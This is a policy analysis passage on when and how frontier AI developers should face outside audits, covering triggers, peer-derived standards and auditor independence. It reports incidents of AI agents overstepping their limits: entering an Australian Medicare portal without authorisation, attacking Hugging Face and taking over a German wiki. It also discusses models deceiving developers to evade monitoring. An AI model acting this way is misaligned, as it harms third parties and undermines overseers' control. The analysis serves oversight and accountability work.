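The most obvious trigger is a critical safety incident, which the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines as any of four events: someone accesses a model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them; a catastrophic risk causes actual harm; the developer loses control of the model; or the model deceives the developer to get around its monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the second requires harm, so the definition covers some near misses. However, an incident that nobody detects can't trigger an audit. The bill also doesn't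 define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that reaches the internet from a closed test and then does nothing.

Auditing a model when it crosses a capability threshold brings in outsiders before anything has gone wrong, but it depends on the test being accurate. In the earlier example, novices with a two-hour limit scored 37% against a threshold of 40%. That score would not have triggered an audit, even though an auditor should have questioned the time limit. A developer could set the audit trigger below the threshold for stronger safeguards, at 30% for instance. It should also treat a missed test as a trigger, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid an audit is to skip the test.

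A substantial change to a model can make an old audit irrelevant. The bill's examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further for their own purposes. Since nobody can recall published weights, an audit of that decision has to come before the release. Small changes are harder to handle because ten minor updates may together alter a model more than one big one, even though none would trigger an audit alone. Auditors can detect this cumulative change by comparing the current model with the version they last examined, rather than with last month's version.

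Outsiders can easily see when a developer weakens its safety framework if the law requires the company to publish it. The bill gives a developer 30 days to publish its reasons for a material change, but the change does not automatically trigger an audit. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 would have set off a trigger for weakened frameworks. Companies may describe a weakening as a clarification, so the auditor should read every material change and decide whether it deserves more work, which might take two days. This trigger would miss a framework that stays the same while the models become more dangerous, so a year without a review of the framework should also count as a trigger.

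Employees may use a new model for months before the public does, and an audit trigger tied to release would miss that period. A trigger for heavy internal use would need a definition of "heavy". The number of employees using the model is easy to count but a poor measure, because one automated run with internet access could do more damage than a thousand employees asking questions. Better measures are whether the model can act without a person approving each step and whether it can reach systems outside the company. Under the bill, large developers provide a summary of their internal-use risks about every three months, which is frequent, but they write the summary themselves.

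A whistleblower's report may be the only way to learn of a result that a manager has hidden. The bill lets members of the public, including employees, send confidential incident reports to the Department of Commerce. But it requires the Under Secretary to review only developers' reports, and it does not protect employees from retaliation. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the head of internal audit could spend a week checking a report before it triggers a full audit, unless the report concerns internal audit.

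The departure of the chief risk officer is a useful trigger because it has a clear date and a company can't hide it for long. The officer may have lost an argument over safety, and the vacancy is a risk in any case, as at Silicon Valley Bank. The board committee could interview the officer first, then call in the auditor if the interview raises a concern or the post stays empty for 30 days. This trigger doesn't work at a company that has no such post, and it misses an officer who stays but loses their staff. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. Such a reorganisation may be harmless, but closing a risk team should also trigger an audit to check that somebody still does each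 of the team's jobs.

### How the FRONTIER Act combines dates and events

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed scheme of any current American text. The verification organisation would decide how often to report on a very large developer based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change, but it would have to report at least every six months. Two further provisions cover events between reports.

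The first lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order an ad hoc assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, see whether the developer has made the recommended repairs, or respond to a significant change in risk. The bill's examples of such changes are critical safety incidents and substantial modifications to a developer's "model, system, or operations." "Operations" could arguably include heavy internal use or the closure of a risk team. But the Under Secretary never has to order an assessment, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing one.

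The other provision would require the verification organisation to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that one of its earlier conclusions no longer holds. It might decide that the developer's safeguards are no longer adequate, that the repairs it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government has become inaccurate. New information, an unexpected ability or a material change to a model could lead to such a determination.

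The table gives an invented example set in 2029, when the assessments could be in full operation. It assumes that everybody takes the full time the bill allows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2029 | The regular report finds the safeguards adequate; the next one is due by 15 July |
| 1 March | The verification organisation determines that this finding no longer holds |
| 4 March | Deadline for referring the case to the Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
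| 8 March | The Under Secretary and the developer receive the supplemental report |
| 15 March | The developer tells the organisation what it has done or will do |
| 22 March | The organisation gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 29 March | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary |

The Under Secretary would have the whole file 28 days after the determination. Without the supplemental report, the government might have heard nothing from the organisation until July, 136 days after it. The supplemental report does not postpone the July one, which is sensible because a developer might otherwise welcome a narrow review in March as a way to delay a full one. A developer that missed its own deadlines could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

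The timetable is fast once it starts, but the bill sets no deadline for the verification organisation to determine whether an incident undermined its earlier finding. The organisation could take two months to decide, and the seven days would begin only after that. The developer also has no explicit duty to tell the organisation about an incident. It has to provide information "upon request", and its incident reports go to the Department of Commerce. Congress could fix both problems by requiring the developer to send each incident report to the organisation and the Department at the same time, and by giving the organisation 14 days to say whether its last finding still stands.

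The bill doesn't extend either provision to developers in the "large" tier. Such a developer would have to report the theft of its model's weights within 72 hours, but its next audit might be eleven months away.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident at OpenAI in June 2026 shows how these triggers might work. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the model was for internal use only and did not have the same safeguards as its public products.

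Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach, based on emails and messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered a portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after another 29 days.

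Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, said that the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he calls the impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting the incident "utterly unacceptable". *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a later review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concludes that "the initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate".

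The next table applies the seven triggers to the breach, on the assumption that each had been in force at the time.

| Trigger | Would it have fired? | When | Who had to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Probably, if "loss of control" includes an agent acting without authorisation | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| Capability threshold | Unclear from the public accounts | Before the breach, if at all | The staff who tested the model's hacking ability |
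| Substantial change | No, because the model was not on public release | – | – |
| Weaker framework | No | – | – |
| Internal use | Yes, if it covers training runs with internet access | Before 19 June | The team that gave the model access |
| Whistleblower's report | Possibly | Late May | Any employee who saw agents misbehaving |
| Risk officer's departure | No, since OpenAI relied on a group and not on one officer | – | – |

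The timing of the incident trigger is the easiest to work out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours to report once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. If OpenAI's record of 12 August contained such facts, the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the email to Services Australia. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an ad hoc assessment. But OpenAI might have argued that it never lost control, because the agent was working on the task its staff had set and they could have switched it off. Any report would have gone to Washington, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the victim.

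A trigger based on the amount of damage would almost certainly not have fired. According to PM&C's review, the incident is important less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. An auditor would be interested for a similar reason, since an agent that collects harmless statistics by entering a government system without permission might do the same where the data is dangerous. The incident trigger should therefore depend on what the model did and what it could have reached, as well as on the harm.

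Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to wanting to complete its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, but an investigation has no natural end, so a deadline that runs from a reasonable belief works better than one that runs from a finished report.

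OpenAI says it did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, so no reporting deadline could have shortened that period. In July, in a separate incident, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed "billions" of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the breach. One incident led to the discovery of another, which is good evidence for event triggers, although OpenAI started this review itself. The case suggests that an audit after an incident should also search past records for similar events.

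A half-yearly calendar would probably have done worse. If the verification organisation had reported at the end of June and December, its first report would have come 11 days after the breach, when nobody at OpenAI was looking for a breach, and its second 195 days after. With a duty to file supplemental reports, the organisation could have reconsidered its last finding in July, as soon as it heard about Hugging Face. If it had waited until it heard about the Medicare breach and made its determination on 12 August, its supplemental report would have been due on 19 August.

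The public accounts do not show whether a capability threshold would have brought in an auditor before the breach, but two other triggers could have. One is an employee's report. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, OpenAI teams saw misaligned agent activity in late May and failed to raise the alarm. An audit that began on 1 June would not have finished by 19 June, but the board committee could have restricted the agents' internet access while the auditors worked.

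The other is the internal-use trigger, which looks the most promising because it depends on a decision that people know they are making, such as connecting a model to the internet, rather than on a discovery. If the rules had required a short outside review before a model with reduced safeguards could reach other organisations' systems, the auditor could have asked what would stop it from entering them and who would be watching. The answers might not have prevented the breach, but they might have led to monitoring that found it sooner than mid-August.

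The Australian case shows that a trigger also needs someone to read the notice promptly. OpenAI's email went to an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff read it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. PM&C's review recommends that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A reporting deadline for developers will achieve more if notices go to an office staffed around the clock.

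### Too many alarms, or none

A loose trigger would soon overwhelm the auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026, according to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If a developer had 20,000 such episodes and only one in a thousand led to an audit, the resulting 20 audits, at six weeks each, would keep one team busy for more than two years. Auditing every model update would cause the same problem. A company that changes its model every two weeks makes 26 changes a year, and a six-week audit of each would occupy three teams full time.

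A trigger that is too broad takes safety researchers away from their work, and it might lead staff to stop recording minor episodes, since any entry in the log could bring in an auditor. The developer should therefore record every episode, and the auditor's response should depend on the record. For most episodes, reading the entry is enough. A puzzling episode might need a phone call and a look at the test records, and one audit could cover several similar episodes.

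Narrower definitions make it more likely that an event that warrants an audit won't trigger one, especially if the developer decides when they apply. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had not told the public and confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. It then promised to publish rules for disclosing such behaviour (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

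Direct questions produced little more information. OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to a letter at the end of August. In its reply, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the U.S. Congress, complained that the company had declined to describe or count them. By then, OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach.

OpenAI has since become more open. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six incidents on 16 September and began to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety issues. A month later it disclosed four more. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Staff may think an episode is minor,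 or nobody may have looked, so these delays need not mean bad faith. In either case, a trigger that only the developer can declare fails to start an audit on time.

Letting several parties trigger an audit is safer. The board committee, the outside auditor and the regulator should each be able to do so without the chief executive's agreement. If an AI agent has entered another organisation's systems, that organisation should be able to ask the auditor directly for an audit, since it may know about the incident before the developer does. Events with a clear date, such as a release of weights or the risk officer's departure, should trigger an audit or preliminary review automatically, unless the auditor agrees in writing that it is unnecessary.

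Every quarter, the auditor could check a random sample of the episodes that the developer logged but dismissed as minor. If 5% of those dismissals were wrong, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even if the log contained 20,000 entries. If only 1% were wrong, the same chance would require a sample of about 300. Finding a serious episode in the sample should trigger an audit of both the episode and the developer's reasons for dismissing it.

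## Using peer companies' practice to set the audit standard

A rule that requires a new audit once a model has grown "substantially" needs a numerical threshold. The auditor also needs standards to judge the company against, such as how long a test with novices should last. Legislators could write these details into the law or let an official set them. The law could also adopt a peer-derived standard, based on what comparable developers already do.

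One reason to base the audit standard on peer companies' practice is that companies have more technical expertise than the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to set safety standards, but its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, accepts that "the deepest technical expertise sits with the developers". An official who has never run a hacking test may not know whether it should take two hours or eight, but would notice if four out of five developers took eight.

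Practice also changes faster than rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the first minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would then review them at least once a year. Developers can release several major models between reviews. A rule that refers to current practice changes along with it, without new rulemaking.

Peers' practice is also evidence of what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues point out that a firm commitment by one company makes it harder for others to argue that such a commitment is impractical or premature.

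The drawback is that each developer helps to write the rule it must follow, simply by deciding how careful to be.

### Where the idea appears

The FRONTIER Act, the Illinois act and the White House Accord each contain part of this scheme, but none uses peers' practice to determine both when an audit is due and what standard the company must meet. The full version discussed below combines their parts.

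The U.S. House of Representatives bill refers to common practice in three places. A large developer's framework must include information on how the company incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". A developer could arguably satisfy this by describing a yearly review of other companies' frameworks, even if it adopted little from them. Compliance auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing approaches". Financial auditors have detailed written standards, but auditors of frontier developers have very few, so at first the phrase might mean whatever the first few audit firms do. For adequacy assessments, the Under Secretary must take "best practices" into account when setting minimum requirements, so industry practice informs the requirements but the government decides them.

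The bill also requires audit methods to keep up with technology, independently of peer companies' practice. Each applicant for a licence as an independent verification organisation must propose its own tests and explain how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". "Consensus" could be a weak test, because a practice that one leading developer rejects may not count. The act also encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their public reports on new models. The duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as the audit duty, according to the law firm Crowell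 & Moring's alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The first Illinois auditors will therefore have no earlier conduct under that duty to examine, although California's law will have applied to many of the same companies for two years.

The accord relies on agreement among competitors. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Zuckerberg called it a start and an accord "that the whole industry could come to". Terms that every competitor will sign are likely to be close to what the least willing one already accepts. The six sets of internal standards due in January would give outside auditors a better basis for a peer-derived standard than published frameworks do, if the auditors could compare them.

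Companies' practice can also follow the law, which makes it less useful as an independent source. Crowell & Moring report that on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. If other developers do the same, a regulator who looks to their frameworks for guidance will partly find the states' own wording.

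### Reading a standard off twelve frameworks

METR compared the frameworks of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues rated, and sorted their contents into nine common elements. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify how often to test models, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

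A law that required whatever most developers do would therefore include all nine elements, but elements this general demand little. METR counts all twelve frameworks as covering accountability, while Stelling and colleagues found nothing about internal audit in seven of them. Comparing developers on accountability in general would produce a very different standard from comparing them on internal audit. A peer-derived standard still requires someone to judge how specific the comparison should be.

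Stelling and colleagues' "peer ceiling" is a more demanding measure. For each of their 65 criteria, they took the highest score any of the twelve developers achieved, then combined those scores using the rating's usual weights. The result is the score a company would get if it copied the best framework provision on every criterion.

For example, the best scores on four of the governance criteria were 75% for Anthropic's risk officer, 50% for Microsoft's internal audit, 90% for G42's external audit, and 90% for the board committees of OpenAI and Naver. If these were the only criteria and had equal weight, a company that matched the best score on each would get 76%. Anthropic would get 50%, and OpenAI 35%.

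Across all the criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median company's 18%. The results vary by subject:

| Part of the rating | Median developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

A regulator could ask a developer why it has not adopted a provision that a competitor has. That would achieve a lot on governance but less on risk analysis, where even the best provisions together score only 39%. Copying the best peer would still leave developers weak at looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, where no framework scored above 10%, and at letting outside testers report their findings without interference, where all twelve scored zero.

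The best provision may also come from a company that has had little reason to use it. Developers outside the leading five have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from them, but also that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises. A regulator should therefore check that a company has carried out a practice before requiring others to copy it.

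The choice of peers also matters. Limiting the group to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would raise the median overall score from 18% to 21%. But it would lower the median governance score from 20% to 16%, because three of the five score poorly on governance. The law should define the group in advance so that nobody can choose peers to get the result they want.

### Five developers and one trigger

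An invented example shows how a peer-derived trigger could work. Five developers have each published a rule for when to call in an outside auditor again, based on growth since the last audit in capability-relevant compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency). Developer A calls for a new audit after growth of 2 times, B and C after 4 times, D after 6 times and E after 10 times.

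The regulator wants one threshold for all five companies and could choose the strictest, the median or the most lenient. If each company's compute quadruples every year, it takes 12 × log(m) / log(4) months to grow by a factor of m.

| Rule | Threshold at first | Time between audits | Threshold after C moves from 4 to 10 | Time between audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest peer | 2 times | 6 months | 2 times | 6 months |
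| Median | 4 times | 12 months | 6 times | 15.5 months |
| Most lenient peer | 10 times | 20 months | 10 times | 20 months |

The strictest-peer rule gives the most frequent audits, but it lets one company set everybody's costs. Developer A might have chosen 2 because its models are unusually risky, or because it has a large audit team and knows its competitors do not. The other four developers would also have reason to press A to relax its rule, and A might stop publishing its strictest practices.

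The most-lenient rule requires no change from the five companies, since they all already meet it. It is useful only for constraining a newcomer that would otherwise do less.

The median looks like a sensible compromise. It doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest values are, so E could announce a threshold of 1,000 without changing it. An average would be much easier to manipulate. The five thresholds average 5.2, but if C raised its threshold from 4 to 100, the average would rise to 24.4.

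But the median is sensitive to changes near the middle. The original thresholds are 2, 4, 4, 6 and 10. When C moves from 4 to 10, they become 2, 4, 6, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 4 to 6. This gives every company, including C, another three and a half months between required audits. If A, B or D then also moved to 10, the median would rise to 10, the same as under the most-lenient rule. Two of the five companies could therefore weaken the standard this far without discussing it.

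Real frameworks contain similar thresholds, although they trigger a developer's own tests of a model, not an outside audit. METR quotes a version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, under which the company would fully reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements. Naver aims to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. One figure measures computing power and the other performance, so a regulator could not take the median of the two. OpenAI's framework gives no number and refers instead to "unexpectedly significant increases" in capability. The regulator would have to make developers report in the same units before it could use a numerical peer standard.

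### Keeping the standard from slipping

Developer C only had to publish a weaker rule; it didn't need to break one or hide anything. Its competitors also benefit, so they have little reason to complain.

A developer can also weaken its stated practice by replacing a number with a description. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework no longer gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" research, and refers only to "historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and no longer promised outside testing of its safeguards. These changes may not mean that the companies' internal practice is weaker, but they leave a regulator with less to compare.

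The law should say how to treat a developer that stops publishing a number. If C deleted its threshold and the regulator left C out of the calculation, the median of the remaining four would rise from 4 to 5, and C would have loosened the rule by being vague. If the regulator kept using C's last published number, the median would stay at 4.

Another remedy is to calculate the threshold each company must meet from the other companies' practice. The other four developers' own thresholds are 2, 4, 6 and 10, so C would have to meet a threshold of 5 whether its own was 4 or 10. Moving from 4 to 10 would only help C's competitors, for example by loosening the threshold A must meet from 5 to 8. This removes C's direct reason to weaken its practice, but two developers could still help each other by both weakening theirs. The remedy would also give competitors slightly different rules, which they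 might reasonably call unfair.

A standard that can only get stricter is simpler. Each year, the regulator would compare the existing threshold with the new median and use whichever was stricter. C's move would then have no effect, because the existing threshold of 4 is stricter than the new median of 6. If B and D later tightened their thresholds to 3, the median and the required threshold would both fall to 3, and the required threshold would not rise again.

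With this floor in place, a developer that tries a stricter practice might help make it permanent before knowing whether it works, so some developers would wait, or experiment without publishing the results. The regulator could reduce this problem by leaving new practices out of the calculation for a year.

ARI proposes a floor of this kind but rejects the automatic calculation. Under its blueprint, a federal regulator would regularly update minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. The regulator would draw on the companies' commitments and research, government testing, independent science and the results of earlier examinations, but would use its own judgment instead of "averaging industry custom". If one developer showed that a stronger measure was practical, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. It could also require more than any company yet does.

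ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, provided that the public's margin of safety did not shrink. This flexibility is useful because a test that everyone runs today may be pointless in two years. But it would be hard to show that a new safeguard gives the same margin as an old one. The requirement to preserve that margin would also expire after nine years, along with the rest of the system, unless Congress renewed it.

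ARI's approach is better for the content of an audit, where the regulator has to compare things as different as a filter and a board committee. But it requires officials with enough expertise to disagree with the companies, a need that a peer-derived standard was meant to avoid. An automatic rule with a floor is better for a numerical trigger, because the regulator only needs comparable figures. It could also be a stopgap while the government hires those officials.

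### When a rival relaxes its safeguards

Several developers' frameworks already depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if its model added little risk beyond that created by a competitor without equivalent safeguards. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much its model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

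A reasonable argument for these clauses is that holding back a model may prevent little harm if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous one, and the more careful company loses customers to its competitor. The Frontier Model Forum has made a similar point about thresholds that stay fixed while competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

But five developers might each add a risk too small to matter by itself and together add a substantial one. A second model also gives criminals an alternative if the first developer improves its filters. And two companies can each cite the other's practice to justify a lower standard, so that neither feels responsible for it.

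These clauses would be particularly harmful when combined with a peer-derived standard that has no floor. In the invented example, A and B audit more often than the median rule requires after C's move. If their frameworks let them match less careful competitors, they could cite C and also move to 10. The median would then be 10, and the two most cautious developers would have given up their stricter practice without breaking a promise.

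A regulator could stop this by leaving out of the calculation any change that a developer justifies by pointing to a competitor. The developer might still relax its own safeguards, if the law allowed, but doing so could not lower the standard for others.

An auditor can also check whether a developer used such a clause properly, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework offers useful conditions for doing so. OpenAI said it would adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment and concluding that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The auditor could ask for evidence that each condition was met. The developer should also set an end date for the adjustment, since a temporary response to one rival's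 release could otherwise remain in force long after that rival had fixed the problem.

### Tugboats, reactors and chemical plants

American courts have long refused to treat an industry's custom as proof of reasonable care. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when two of the barges sank in a gale. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug owners did not supply receivers. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

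Hand used peers' practice as evidence. Some owners had fitted receivers, and he concluded that "they were right, and the others too slack". This is close to a strictest-peer rule, but Hand first had to decide that the stricter practice was sensible. He also made clear that a precaution can be necessary even if nobody takes it. On that reasoning, a developer could not excuse failing to look for unknown risks by showing that all twelve frameworks neglect them. The precedent is limited because the court ruled more than four years after the barges sank, whereas an audit standard has to work before an accident.

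The nuclear industry shows how peers can put pressure on one another beforehand. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its review teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. They compare the plant with INPO's standards of excellence rather than with the average plant, and those standards are meant to go beyond the government's minimum rules. INPO gives each plant a confidential rating, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor review can raise a company's premiums as well as embarrass it.

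INPO has also needed a regulator's backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's management, and the top executives left. American plants became more reliable in the decades after INPO's creation, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

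Peer review would be harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear companies. Nuclear companies mostly served different regions and had little reason to hide good safety practices from each other, while frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Frontier developers also have no mutual insurer that could charge careless members higher premiums. But they share one of the nuclear industry's strongest motives, since a catastrophe at one company could lead to severe restrictions on all of them. Peer reviewers could probably examine a developer's incident response or the security of its model weights without learning much about its next product.

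The chemical industry's experience is less encouraging. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that required members to commit to codes of practice on safety and pollution. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside verification and no effective penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic emissions and found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than other chemical companies, after allowing for differences such as size and type of business.

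King and Lenox attribute the result to companies' ability to enjoy the programme's good reputation without doing the work. Selection may also explain part of it, since companies with worse pollution records were more likely to join. The study measured emissions, not accidents, which the programme might have reduced. Even so, the study gives a clear reason to doubt peer standards that nobody enforces. The association later required members to obtain outside certification.

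The White House Accord currently looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. It provides for outside auditors, which Responsible Care initially did not require, but companies face no penalty for ignoring the auditors' findings. An insurer or a large customer could supply some of the pressure to act on them. For instance, a government agency that buys AI models could refuse to renew a contract until the developer fixes the problems an auditor found.

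### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law limits how far developers can go in writing a common standard themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain competition. Competitors may develop technical standards together, and courts usually weigh a standard's effects before deciding whether it is lawful. An agreement on how to test models for hacking ability would probably carry little legal risk, but an agreement not to release new models before June would carry much more, even if the companies wanted the time for safety tests.

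A good motive is not in itself a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not overrule that decision.

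Competitors can also misuse a safety standard to keep others out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe opposed a proposal to allow plastic pipe for electrical wiring in a private safety code that many states adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association responsible for the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the association's influence on state law did not make the steel companies immune from an antitrust suit. A large AI developer could similarly support an audit requirement that only a company with hundreds of safety staff could meet. A smaller developer should therefore have a way to show that a different method works equally well.

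The safest arrangement is for each developer to choose its own practice and report it separately to the regulator, which then sets the standard, so the companies would not need to agree on anything. A company can generally match a competitor's published practice lawfully if it decides to do so independently, but this also means that antitrust law would not stop one company, and then another, from separately weakening its rules. Congress could go further and protect joint work on tests and incident reports, but not on prices, customers or release dates.

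The regulator should also be careful about what it publishes. If everyone knows that a developer must have an audit whenever its compute has grown fourfold, competitors can use the announcement of an audit to work out how quickly the company is expanding. The regulator could avoid most of this problem by publishing the common threshold at once and the date of each audit several months later. The auditor and the regulator would still know the date immediately.

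## Choosing an auditor and protecting its independence

An auditor judging whether a developer meets a standard has a reason to write a mild report if a harsh one could lose them the client. This conflict of interest exists in almost every industry where companies hire their own auditors, so it matters who picks the auditor, who pays and who can end the contract.

### Four ways to match auditor and developer

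| Arrangement | Independence | Cost | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer picks and pays any auditor it likes | Weakest, because a strict auditor can lose the client | Lowest, because auditors compete on price | The developer knows which skills the job needs but may not want them |
| The developer picks and pays an auditor from a licensed list | Somewhat better, but the auditor still depends on the client | Higher, because fewer firms qualify | Meets a minimum, if the licensing office can recognise competence |
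| A regulator assigns the auditor and pays from a common pool | Strong, though the auditor now depends on the regulator | Higher still, but developers can share it through a levy | Good if the regulator matches auditors to the job |
| The government audits directly | Free of the developer's money but open to political pressure | Falls on taxpayers or a levy | Hard to hire on public salaries, but best placed to handle secrets about weapons |

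Suppose two firms bid to audit the developer whose novices had only two hours for the pathogen exercise. One proposes to repeat the exercise with a full day, and the other proposes to read the written test procedure for a tenth of the price. A developer that is free to choose can take the cheaper bid. A licensing office might exclude the cheaper firm, but if both firms are licensed, the developer can still choose the less demanding one. The developer loses that option only if someone else chooses the auditor.

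All the American laws, bills and commitments discussed here let the developer choose its auditor, though the FRONTIER Act would require a licensed firm for adequacy assessments.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on taking the choice of auditor away from companies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

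Since 1996, factories in Gujarat, India, with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to both the factory and the regulator. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

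Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they chose at random:

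1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

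Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors.

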